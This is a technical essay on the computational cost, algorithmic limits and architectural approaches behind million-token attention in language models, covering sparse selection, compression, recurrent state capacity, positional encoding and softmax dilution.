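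The network used dense attention and was more than 2,000 times the size of the one that Child and colleagues had run on a million steps. It could find one number hidden almost anywhere in a million tokens, but when it had to return two, it scored between 0.67 and 0.69. Even retrieving one number depended on the fine-tuning data. Accuracy was 31 percent after fine-tuning only on ordinary chat, and 96 percent when questions about long documents made up 30 percent of the mix. The hardware premise of the 2019 claim therefore holds for a model of useful size, but a model that can process a million tokens still has to be trained to retrieve information from them.

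### Whether a faster algorithm could exist

Attention maps n queries, keys and values to n vectors, so it isn't obvious that computing it should take n² time. The evidence that it does depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about logical formulas with N variables in which each clause involves at most k of them. Trying every assignment of true and false takes 2^N attempts. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm finishes in time 2^((1−ε)N), so exhaustive search is close to the best possible.

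The conjecture is connected to attention by the problem of finding the closest pair between two sets of n vectors. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can solve this problem, even approximately, much faster than by checking all n² pairs. We can turn one set into queries and the other into keys so that close pairs get high scores. A fast algorithm for attention would then find a close pair quickly, which would disprove the conjecture.

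Keles and colleagues showed in 2022, under the same hypothesis, that computing attention almost exactly takes nearly quadratic time when the vectors are long and have large entries. In 2023, Alman and Song found a sharp threshold for heads whose width grows like log n. A nearly linear algorithm gives very accurate results if the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), but high accuracy takes nearly n² time once the entries reach that size.

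The easy case excludes much of what makes attention useful, because it prevents a head from focusing on one relevant step. To keep half the weight, that step needs a score margin that grows like log n. With entries well below √(log n), no step can reach that margin when n is large, so the weights are spread over many steps. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, make the same objection and give an algorithm that works for entries of any size. Its running time is roughly n^(2−1/d) for heads of fixed width d. This is much faster than quadratic time for a width of 1 or 2, but at a width of 128 and a million steps it reduces the running time by only about 10 percent, before counting the algorithm's own overhead.

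The 2023 bound also ruled out only extremely precise algorithms, so a fast one with an error of, say, 1 percent was still possible. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that, under the same conjecture, no algorithm substantially faster than n² can guarantee an error below 1/2 on every input, even if all the values lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm that always outputs 1/2 is already never off by more than that. Preparing the cache in advance doesn't help, and even then no method that takes much less than n time per token can guarantee finding the few keys that receive most of the weight.

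These results concern the worst possible input. Haverbeck and colleagues stress that fast methods can still work well on typical inputs, or come with guarantees for inputs with a known structure, and methods that select part of the past depend on this. The bounds also apply only to softmax attention, not to layers that replace it. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) notes that Alman and Song extended their result to the gradients used in training, and to attention with the commonly used rotary positional encoding.

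### What a million tokens costs today

Customers of the large laboratories can now simply pay for a million steps of input. Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from an existing cache. Filling the window costs $8, and a maximum-length answer of 128,000 tokens adds about $5. For a follow-up question, reading the cached part costs 20 cents.

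In October 2025, Anthropic charged double for input to its Sonnet models when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. By March 2026, it had dropped the surcharge for two newer models, according to *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (Willison, 2026). A flat price doesn't show that the cost per token is flat. The company may be averaging over short and long prompts, or its models may not use dense attention in every layer.

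OpenAI charges more per token for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input price for the whole request and raises the output price by half. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and the largest the model accepts, 922,000 tokens, costs $18.44. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, costs $0.20 per million tokens of long input.

Providers can charge separately for storing a prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, Google lists $4 per million tokens to read a long prompt and $4.50 per million tokens per hour to keep it cached, so storing a long prompt for an hour costs more than reading it.

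## Attending to part of the past: selection, compression and recurrent memory

Dense attention over a million steps is feasible but computationally demanding, and many recent models avoid it in most or all of their layers. Suppose a novel names a ferryman, Joost, once at step 200,000, and the model needs that name to predict the next word at step 1,000,000. Dense attention compares the current query directly with the key for "Joost", along with every other key. The less demanding designs differ in how the name can still affect the prediction 800,000 steps later.

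With a fixed pattern, the designer chooses in advance which earlier steps each step can attend to, so the name "Joost" usually has to pass through intermediate steps. With content-based selection, the current step can attend to the name directly, but only if a search finds it among a million candidates. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state at every step and doesn't store the individual steps, so the name is available only if the state still contains it after 800,000 updates.

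### Fixed patterns

In the 2019 strided pattern with a stride of 1,024, information about Joost would pass through step 200,256. BigBird, which Google researchers published in 2020, instead combines a local window with some random connections and a few global tokens, which exchange information with every step. But Google designed BigBird for reading a complete text, where a global token can use information from later steps. In an autoregressive model, the causal mask would prevent a global token at the start of the novel from receiving Joost's name.

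In LongNet, published by Microsoft researchers in 2023, each step attends densely to nearby steps and more and more sparsely to those further in the past, so the total work grows in proportion to length. The researchers timed the attention operation on sequences of up to a billion tokens, but their language-modeling tests stopped at about 32,000. The billion-token test therefore shows only that the computation can run at that length. Designers of large language models have since mostly moved to attention patterns that depend on the content.

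### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced the best-known selection method in 2025. In each layer, a small network called the indexer gives every earlier step a relevance score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the score of an earlier step s for the current step t as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head multiplies its query by the earlier step's key, ReLU replaces a negative product with zero, and w determines how much each head counts at the current step. If two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their products with the key for "Joost" are 3 and −1, the name scores 2.1. The layer keeps the 2,048 steps with the highest scores and computes ordinary softmax attention over only those steps.

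"Joost" gets attention weight only if it ranks among the top 2,048 of the million steps, or about 0.2 percent. If it does, it competes with fewer steps than under dense attention, so it needs a score margin of 7.6 instead of 13.8 to get half the weight.

DeepSeek built this model from a finished one with dense attention and a 128,000-token window. It froze that model and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to reproduce the distribution of the dense attention weights. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. Throughout, the indexer learned only by imitating the main attention, not from the prediction loss. An indexer trained this way should be good at finding the tokens the original model would have attended to, but it may miss others that would have helped.

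DeepSeek found that the sparse model did not perform substantially worse than its dense predecessor on short or long tasks. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents. The two models share most of their training, so these comparisons mostly reflect the change in attention, but they don't extend to a million tokens.

For 1,048,576 steps, keeping 2,048 per query reduces the number of query-key pairs in the attention itself by a factor of 256. However, the indexer must score every earlier step to choose which to keep, so it still handles all 550 billion pairs, and *IndexCache* (2026) points out that it does so again in every layer. Each score takes little computation, because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit arithmetic, but the total still grows with the square of the length. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and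 colleagues (2026) timed one sparse attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model whose indexer already scores blocks of four steps instead of single ones. At 10 million tokens, indexing took 98 percent of the time needed to process the prompt. If indexing had taken no time, the layer would have been 58 times faster.

One remedy is to index in fewer layers. Neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets of steps, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), so a layer can reuse an earlier layer's selection. This reduces the indexing computation by a constant factor but doesn't change how it grows with sequence length.

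### Searching groups of steps

Latent Sparse Attention selects groups of similar keys before attending to individual steps. It takes the keys in blocks of 512, projects them into a smaller space, adds up every four consecutive keys, and merges the results into 64 buckets of similar content. Each bucket has a centroid, the normalized sum of its keys. The model scores the centroids against each query, selects the best buckets, and attends to about 4,096 steps from them, plus the most recent 512 steps and the first four. Kubicek and colleagues trained only the projections, on 352 million tokens, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

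*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, first selects groups of steps, then scores the steps individually. It splits every 1,024 keys into groups of eight that point in similar directions, and packs eight groups into a page. Each page gets the score of its best group. The method retrieves the highest-scoring pages, scores all their keys with the original indexer and keeps the top 2,048.

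Using the best group's score matters in a case like Joost's, where an average would hide one relevant group among seven irrelevant ones. When Zhang and colleagues ranked pages by the mean group score instead, the method recovered 4.2 percentage points less of the attention weight on the distant past at a million tokens, but only 1.1 points less at 64,000.

| Method | What was timed | Compared with | At 1M tokens | At 10M tokens |
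|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, on GLM-5.3-Flash | one layer reading the prompt | its own sparse attention | 3.5× | 22.7× |
| Latent, on GLM-5.3-Flash | whole model, time to first token | its own sparse attention | 1.1× | 2.2× |
| Latent, on Qwen3.8-27B | whole model, time to first token | dense attention | 1.5× | 9.2× |
| LongCat Recall | choosing the steps | DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 4.7× | – |
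| LongCat Recall | whole model | DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 1.9–2.0× | – |

Whole models speed up much less than single layers, because the rest of the network takes as long to run as before. The gain is still substantial at 10 million tokens, where Qwen3.8-27B took 76 minutes to produce its first token with dense attention and about 8 with Latent Sparse Attention. At a million tokens, the simpler method of scoring blocks of four consecutive steps was faster than clustering and ran at 2.3 times the speed of dense attention.

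Kubicek and colleagues tested accuracy on RULER's 13 tasks. On Qwen3.8-27B, their method stayed within 5 points of dense attention up to a million tokens, and at 10 million it scored 63.9 against dense attention's 59.9. I wouldn't read much into this four-point lead, which could easily be chance with only 20 prompts per task at that length. They had also stretched the model far beyond its advertised window, so the result mostly shows that clustering does little further damage to a model that already fails often. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the method trailed the original sparse attention by up to 8 points between 2 and 5 million tokens.

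Zhang and colleagues tested their method on ten standard tasks, such as answering questions about stories. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 45.0, compared with 45.1 for DeepSeek's method and 45.2 for dense attention. The documents in these tasks are far shorter than a million tokens. At a million tokens, with twice the usual number of pages, their search preserved 98 percent of the attention weight on distant steps, relative to scoring every key. This is encouraging, but an average over attention weights, like average prediction loss, can be good even when the search has missed a single name.

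Cluster selection can also lose attention weight, because a centroid can misrank its cluster and opening a whole cluster uses part of the budget on irrelevant steps. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) compared cluster selection with dense attention at 512,000 tokens and found that ranking the clusters perfectly recovered only part of the lost weight.

Both methods reduce the computation needed for search, but in the versions in the table it still grows in proportion to the sequence length. With one centroid for about eight keys, a query at the end of a million steps has to score about 131,000 centroids, and one at the end of 10 million has to score ten times as many. Kubicek and colleagues also tested a version that arranges the buckets in a tree and follows only the best branches, so the work per query grows with the logarithm of the length. On Qwen3.8-27B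 the tree was about as accurate as the flat search, but on GLM-5.3-Flash it scored 55.8 on RULER at 10 million tokens, against 66.8 for the flat search. The hardness results of Haverbeck and colleagues imply that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

All of these systems add the search to a model that learned without it. HiLS-Attention, described in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026), trains the search and the model together. It compresses each chunk of text into a summary and learns end to end which chunks to retrieve. In the small models of *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), each chunk has 63 tokens and a landmark that represents them, and each layer retrieves 32 chunks. Training with sparse attention from the start removes the need to compute dense attention as a teacher. But the HiLS software could not yet split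 a sequence across processors, so the method's value for training on very long sequences is not yet known.

### Compressing the past before searching it

Selection saves time, but the model still stores a key and value for every step, since any of them might be needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a million-token window that also reduces this storage. The model alternates between two kinds of layer.

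Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every four steps into one entry. Each entry is a content-dependent weighted average over eight neighbouring steps, four of which it shares with the previous entry. In the larger version of the model, an indexer then selects 1,024 entries to attend to. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 steps into one entry and attends to all the entries. At 1,048,576 steps, a Compressed Sparse Attention layer searches 262,144 entries, and a Heavily Compressed Attention layer attends to 8,192. Both also attend to the last 128 steps uncompressed.

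"Joost" therefore no longer has its own entry. In the lightly compressed layers, the name shares an entry with a few neighbours, and it can dominate that entry if it is rare, because the weights depend on content. In the heavily compressed layers, it is one of 128 contributions to an entry, which probably holds something closer to the gist of the passage.

At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of the computation per generated token and 10 percent of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. At that length it scored 83.5 on MRCR, a retrieval test, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model can compress this much and still retrieve competitively. DeepSeek reports that retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines beyond that. The score depends on reasoning as well as the attention design, because the same model scored only 44.7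 when it had to answer without reasoning first.

Three months later, DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), whose cache takes 890 bytes per token for the distant past. That is 0.93 GB for a million tokens, while Llama 3 70B needs 344 GB for the same length. Several layers share the same stored entries and often the same selection. In the upper half of the network, one layer scans the whole past and passes on a pool of 16,384 candidate positions. Later layers search only that pool, so they can't select Joost if the first scan misses him. Extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter.

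### Memory of fixed size

Linear attention avoids storing the past altogether. Without the softmax, the output at step t is a sum of earlier values, each multiplied by the product of its key and the current query. The query can then move outside the sum:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s \cdot q_t) = S_t\,q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}$$

The matrix S is the state. Each step adds one value-key product to it and reads from it with a single multiplication by a query. The amount of computation per step is the same at step 10 and at step 10 million.

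When keys overlap, stored values interfere with each other. Suppose each key has two components and each value is a single number. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) then changes the state to (11, 11), and the same query returns 11. At most two keys of this size can be perpendicular to each other, so a third fact has to interfere with at least one of the others.

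Newer versions manage the state better. The delta rule first reads the state's existing value for the new key, here 5.4, and writes only the difference from the new value, 4.6. The query (0.6, 0.8) then returns exactly 10, and (1, 0) returns 7.76, which is closer to the correct 5. Many designs also let old contents decay. To keep half of Joost's trace for 800,000 steps, the decay factor must average at least 0.9999991 per step. A layer can learn to decay some parts of the state more slowly than others, but as *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out, all these variants are still limited by the size of the state matrix.

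State-space layers belong to the same family. They update a fixed-size state with a linear rule from the study of dynamical systems. In Mamba, the best-known example, the rule depends on the input, so the layer can learn, for example, to store a name and skip filler words.

The state can also be the network's own weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, which compresses the context into its weights. An earlier training phase prepares the weights for this. At 128,000 tokens, the method ran 2.7 times faster than full attention and predicted text better, and its advantage did not shrink as the context grew. That is good evidence that distant context can improve prediction even when the model does not attend to it. It does not show that the model can recall an exact name, and the number of weights is fixed,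 like the size of other recurrent states.

### How much a fixed state can hold

The argument against these designs is that a state of B bits can take at most 2^B values, so it cannot distinguish more than 2^B pasts. For long enough inputs, two different texts must leave the same state, and the model will then give the same answers about both. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. They also found that pretrained transformers were much better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving from their input.

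The counting argument alone doesn't rule out storing a million tokens, though. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a million tokens contain at most 15.7 million bits. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) studied a language model with about 130,000 numbers in one layer's state. At 16 bits each, that is 2.1 million bits, so eight such layers would have enough room for the whole text.

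In practice, layers store far less than this. In the same study, small networks trained for recall retrieved about one key-value pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state. Recall grew in proportion to the state's size, and the number of parameters made little difference. At this ratio, one layer of the language model could retrieve about 3,600 pairs, which uses only a few percent of its bits. A novel of a million tokens surely has more than 3,600 details that someone could ask about. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also found that accuracy rose as the state grew, while softmax attention was at least 99.9 percent accurate in every setting.

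But Joost is a single name, so limited capacity can't be why a model forgets it. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained recurrent networks that could recall 32 pairs, then hid 4 pairs among irrelevant material. Accuracy fell to chance at every length they tried. When they trained the same architecture on gradually increasing distances, accuracy rose from 2 percent to 100. Many reported failures of recurrent models may therefore come from how the models were trained. Capacity is still limited, but we can't locate the limit exactly from experiments on models trained in the ordinary way.

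### Keeping a few exact layers

The usual answer to the recall problem is a hybrid, in which most layers are recurrent and a few use attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot introduced in its Kimi Linear model, combines the delta rule with a separate decay rate for each row of the state. Moonshot also uses it in most layers of Kimi K3, which it advertises as having a million-token window. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that the evidence for Kimi K3 at that length consists of benchmark scores, with no measurements of what the model's attention layers do.

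Kubicek and colleagues tested this more directly on a small scale. They trained several versions of a half-billion-parameter model in which 18 of the 24 layers used linear attention. When the other six used full attention, the model scored 34.7 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. When those six could reach back only about 2,560 steps, it scored 3.0. The 18 recurrent linear-attention layers were the same in both versions and had access to the whole text, so nearly all of the long-range recall came from the six full-attention layers. Replacing full attention with Latent Sparse Attention in those six layers lowered the score only to 32.2.

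A hybrid therefore saves most of the cost of attention, but the cost of its exact layers grows with length as before.

### Subquadratic's models

The American company Subquadratic says its model selects steps by content, with attention computation that grows only in proportion to sequence length (*Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small*, June 2026). The company started from an open-weight model, replaced its dense attention and trained mostly on million-token sequences. It reports that the model found a single hidden fact in 100 percent of tests at 1 and 2 million tokens and in 98 percent at 6 and 12 million. The reported score of 99.1 percent on RULER, a more demanding benchmark, is for only 128,000 tokens. Subquadratic says that Appen, a company that supplies and evaluates AI data, independently verified the benchmark results.

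In December, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a model with a 4-million-token window and a RULER score of 92.6 percent at that length. If that figure holds up, it is much better than what Kubicek and colleagues measured for either of their models at 10 million tokens, although that length is greater and beyond those models' intended range. The company's comparison table has no scores for rival models at 4 million tokens.

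The reported speeds fit the claim about growth. Savant returns its first token after 10.3 seconds for a million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million, so four times the input takes 4.4 times as long. For Qwen3.8-27B with dense attention, ten times the input took 70 times as long. These timings don't measure whether the selection finds everything it should, and if the conjecture behind the hardness results is true, a search whose time grows this slowly must fail on some inputs. A score of 92.6 percent on RULER suggests that the benchmark contains few such inputs.

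### Whether this is still self-attention

One could object that none of these successes supports the 2019 claim, because the field reached a million steps by relying less on self-attention. In DeepSeek's models, an indexer finds the distant step, and attention reads only what the indexer selects. In a hybrid, most layers have no attention over individual steps. DeepSeek describes V4 as a backbone for local processing with compressed global context added.

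On the opposing view, selection still counts as self-attention. Child and colleagues made their claim about sparse attention, so a definition that admits only dense attention would exclude the networks in their own paper. Selection also takes a weighted average over individual earlier steps, with weights that depend on content, which is the operation that defines self-attention. Kubicek and colleagues treat full attention as the special case in which the indexer returns every step.

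I find the second view more convincing for selection, but less so as the compression gets heavier, because a model that attends to an average over 128 steps can no longer access any one of them. Purely recurrent models approach the problem differently, and we can learn little about self-attention from their successes. Hybrids are the most informative case, because researchers can remove the attention and measure what the model loses. In the one controlled comparison here, removing it eliminated nearly all of the long-range recall but raised the validation loss only from 1.085 to 1.154.

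## Why models fail beyond the lengths they were trained on

An attention layer with a full cache can draw on every earlier step, but a model trained on sequences of one length often fails abruptly on longer ones. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* tested small models trained on sequences of 8,192 steps. One with dense attention and the most common positional encoding found a number hidden in its input in every test at that length, but in no test at twice that length.

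Models can fail beyond their training lengths for three reasons. Distant steps get positional signals that were absent from training, attention weight spreads over more steps, and few training sequences reward the model for connecting steps that far apart. *Jet-Long* (2026) attributes the failures of most open models to the first two, but the training data also matter.

### Rotary encoding

Most open language models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. It splits each vector into h pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position p, it turns pair n by the angle pω_n, where

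$$\omega_n = B^{-n/h}, \qquad n = 0, \ldots, h-1$$

and B is a constant. When the model multiplies a query by a key m steps earlier, the rotation they share cancels out, so the score depends on the distance and not on the absolute positions:

$$S(m) = \sum_{n} a_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

The contents of the query and key determine a_n and φ_n. Suppose one pair of coordinates rotates by 0.001 radians per step, and the query and key point in the same direction in those coordinates before rotation. The pair's contribution to the score is largest at distance 0, falls to half that at about 1,047 steps, and becomes negative just beyond 1,571.

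In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) work through the settings of Llama 3, which has 64 pairs and B = 500,000. Over 32,768 steps, the fastest pair completes more than 5,000 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs pass through every angle many times during training, but the 22 slowest never complete a turn. The slowest pair reaches 5 degrees at a distance of 32,768 steps and 148 degrees at 1,048,576. A model trained only at the shorter length has had no chance to learn how to use the larger angles.

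### Keeping the angles familiar

In 2023, researchers at Meta proposed position interpolation, which divides every position by s, the factor by which the context grows. If a model is extended from 4,096 steps to 32,768, s is 8, and the last step gets the angles that step 4,096 had before. But the angle between adjacent steps shrinks to an eighth of what it was, which makes those steps harder to tell apart.

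YaRN, from the same year, slows some pairs more than others. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, give the factor for each pair's speed as

$$\gamma_n = (1-\kappa_n)\,\frac{1}{s} + \kappa_n$$

κ is 1 for the fastest pairs, which keep their speed, and 0 for the slowest, which slow down by the full factor. YaRN also sharpens the softmax slightly. LongRoPE, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, used an automated search to choose a separate factor for each pair. It extended models' context to about two million tokens after fine-tuning on sequences of at most 256,000.

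These methods usually need some fine-tuning on long sequences. Gelberg and colleagues found that without it, YaRN behaved much like cutting the input down to the original window. Perplexity stayed level, but the model couldn't retrieve information from further back. They trace this to the slow pairs, which heads use mainly to match content. Slowing these pairs further keeps their angles within the range seen in training but changes the attention scores, especially for distant steps.

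In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, YaRN did better without fine-tuning. It raised the dense model's retrieval of one hidden number from 0 to 99 percent at 16,000 steps, but only to 44 percent at 128,000. The test was fairly lenient because the model received the correct earlier tokens of each answer before predicting the next one.

Wu and colleagues argue that rotary encoding also has a limit that rescaling can't remove. The fast pairs let a head tell adjacent steps apart, but they also make scores fluctuate with distance, so a query about a country might favour "France" over "chair" at one distance and do the reverse at another. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any given comparison has a context length beyond which the head must either reverse it too often or distinguish adjacent positions too weakly. The theorem covers one comparison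 in one head, and a network can use some heads to compare tokens and others to distinguish positions. Current models also seem to have room for improvement, since adjusting the fast pairs without training raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Removing positional encoding

Recent designs often rotate only part of each vector, or none. *DeepSeek-V4* rotates 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and key. HoPE, a variant of RoPE, keeps the rotation in the fast pairs and removes it from the slow ones, so no pair reaches an unfamiliar angle. HiLS, a sparse design, used HoPE and found a hidden number in 99 percent of tests at 512,000 steps, over 60 times its training length. A dense model that also used HoPE found the number in 75 percent of tests at 32,000 steps and in none at 128,000, so unfamiliar angles can't be the only cause of failure.

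NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models have no positional encoding in their attention layers, and neither does Kimi K3, according to SGLang, which develops software for running models. Both also have recurrent layers, which process steps in order and so supply positional information indirectly. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the smallest model's RULER score fell gradually from 66 at 512,000 tokens, the longest length it was trained on, to 54 at a million.

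A network with attention alone can also infer positions, because the causal mask lets the first step attend to one step and the thousandth to a thousand. But what it learns about position may hold only within the training length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* reports results for HiLS trained on short sequences without positional encoding. Between updates 10,000 and 30,000, the model's average retrieval score rose from 82 to 89 at 8,000 steps but fell from 42 to 1 at 128,000 steps. Over the same period, absolute positions within the training length became easier to decode from the model's internal states.

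Gelberg and colleagues instead removed the positional encoding late in training. Models without it learn slowly at first because their attention starts out nearly uniform. They trained a model for 14,000 updates with RoPE and another 2,000 without it, all at the original length. The model matched the perplexity of one that had kept RoPE, and the method also let models retrieve hidden facts from inputs twice as long as those in training.

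### Dilution

Even if every angle is familiar, a relevant step has more competition in a longer sequence. Suppose the key for "Joost", the ferryman in the earlier example, scores g higher than each of the n − 1 other keys, which all score the same. Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores, so we can set the other scores to 0. Each of those keys then adds 1 to the softmax sum, and "Joost" adds e^g. Its weight is

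$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

This equals one half when the margin g is ln(n − 1), which is 8.3 for 4,096 steps and 13.9 for 1,048,576. If a head learns a margin of 8.3 on the shorter sequences and keeps it on the longer ones, the weight of "Joost" falls from 50 percent to 0.4 percent.

Measurements in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) follow this formula closely. The network tested uses a softmax over the whole sequence to allocate capacity among the steps. The share that went to relevant steps fell from 99.2 percent at 128 steps to 67.3 percent at 8,192 and 6.6 percent at 262,144. Fitted to the first figure, the formula predicts 66 and 5.7 percent for the other two. Accuracy at the same lengths fell from 98 percent to 84 and then 3.5 percent.

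A head can learn a larger margin, but only up to a limit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the scores of n keys all lie within a range of width δ, no key can get more than e^δ/n of the weight. They also prove that the scores in a given transformer lie within some fixed range, however long the input. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors. The feedforward layers are continuous functions, so they keep the set bounded, and attention outputs weighted averages, which can't go beyond the values they average. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded in every layer, and so do their dot products, which determine the scores. As n grows, every weight in every head that covers the whole sequence must approach zero.

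The theorem doesn't establish whether a million steps is long enough for this to matter. Veličković and colleagues also measured the range of scores in two of Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. In the smaller model, the average range across heads was 5.7 and the widest was 14.8. If all the irrelevant keys scored at the bottom of the range, a head with the average range could give one key among 1,048,576 only 0.03 percent of the weight, while the head with the widest range could give it 71 percent. In the larger model, the widest range was 32.7, enough to give one key half the weight among more than 100 trillion. Some heads could therefore still concentrate on one key at a million steps, though the actual weights would be lower than these because a typical key scores above the bottom of the range.

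Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent on sets of 16 items, 53.8 percent on 1,024 and 12.4 percent on 16,384. Part of this drop is probably because larger sets have more items near the maximum, which makes the largest harder to pick out.

### Sharpening the softmax

In 2022, Chiang and Cholak proposed multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. When the length increases from 4,096 steps to 1,048,576, the factor is ln(1,048,576)/ln(4,096), or 20/12. This raises a margin of 8.3 to 13.9, so "Joost" again gets half the weight.

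The repair is only partial if the irrelevant keys score unequally. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The few high scores add a lot to the softmax sum, and the margin over the average key that "Joost" needs for half the weight becomes approximately

$$g = \ln(n-1) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

With σ = 2, the required margin is 10.3 at 4,096 steps. At a million steps, multiplying all scores by 20/12 raises the actual margin to 17.2, but it also raises σ to 3.3 and the required margin to 19.4. "Joost" then gets about 10 percent of the weight, compared with 0.4 percent without scaling, which is still far from half. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a sharper softmax is more sensitive to noise and may put too much weight on a distractor.

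In the dense model with HoPE, logarithmic scaling halved the change in entropy between 8,000 and 64,000 steps but only partially restored retrieval. Entropy here measures how widely the attention weights are spread. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the sharpness of each set of weights according to its entropy, which raised accuracy on 1,024 items from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. They call this an ad hoc method and say their theorem still applies to it.

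Training on long sequences can teach a head to produce larger margins. This requires larger weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys, and Veličković and colleagues caution that large weights encourage overfitting. Selecting keys before the softmax avoids the need for larger margins but can miss the right keys. Native Sparse Attention, which selects a fixed number of blocks, had nearly stable entropy up to 64,000 steps in the tests with HoPE. But it found the hidden number in only 25 percent of tests at 32,000 steps, and it ranked the right block first much less often as the context grew.

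Low-precision arithmetic makes small differences between attention weights harder to preserve. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) examined a system that rounds these weights to 8 bits, on contexts of about 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Between 60 and 120 keys shared each available value, and the number was higher in longer contexts.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one even when no earlier step is relevant. Trained transformers usually put much of the spare weight on the first token, called an attention sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received an average of 46.7 percent of the attention weight in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83 percent in one layer. Xiao and colleagues found that a model with a sliding window broke down once the first few tokens left its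 cache, and that keeping four of them in the cache fixed the problem.

A sink adds another term to the dilution formula. If its score is a above the background, the weight of "Joost" is

$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + e^a + n - 2}$$

If the sink takes a share r of the weight when nothing relevant is present, "Joost" needs an extra margin of −ln(1 − r) to get half the weight. That is 0.6 for a sink with 46.7 percent of the weight and 1.8 for one with 83 percent. A strong match takes weight from the sink too, so a sink with half the weight doesn't halve what is available to a relevant step.

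Dilution also affects the sink. If its score exceeds the others by a fixed margin, a sink that receives 46.7 percent of the attention weight at 4,096 steps receives only 0.3 percent at 1,048,576. A head that normally puts its spare weight on the sink would then output an average of a million mostly irrelevant values.

Newer designs give heads an alternative to putting spare attention weight on the first token. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the softmax denominator that has no value vector, so a head's weights can sum to nearly zero. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's output by an input-dependent gate, which cut the first token's average share of attention to 4.8 percent. After both models' contexts were extended, the gated one scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one scored 31.7. However, the gain may not come from removing the sink. In tests on models with about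 a million parameters, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found that the size of the sink and the effect of a fact's position on recall changed independently.

### The shortage of long training data

Even a full-length training sequence has relatively few pairs of distant steps. In a sequence of n steps, a distance of m occurs n − m times, so only a sixteenth of all pairs are more than three quarters of the sequence apart. An and colleagues showed in 2024 that long distances are even rarer in real training data, because most documents are much shorter than the context window. They improved existing models' performance on long inputs without further training by replacing rarely trained distances with more common ones.

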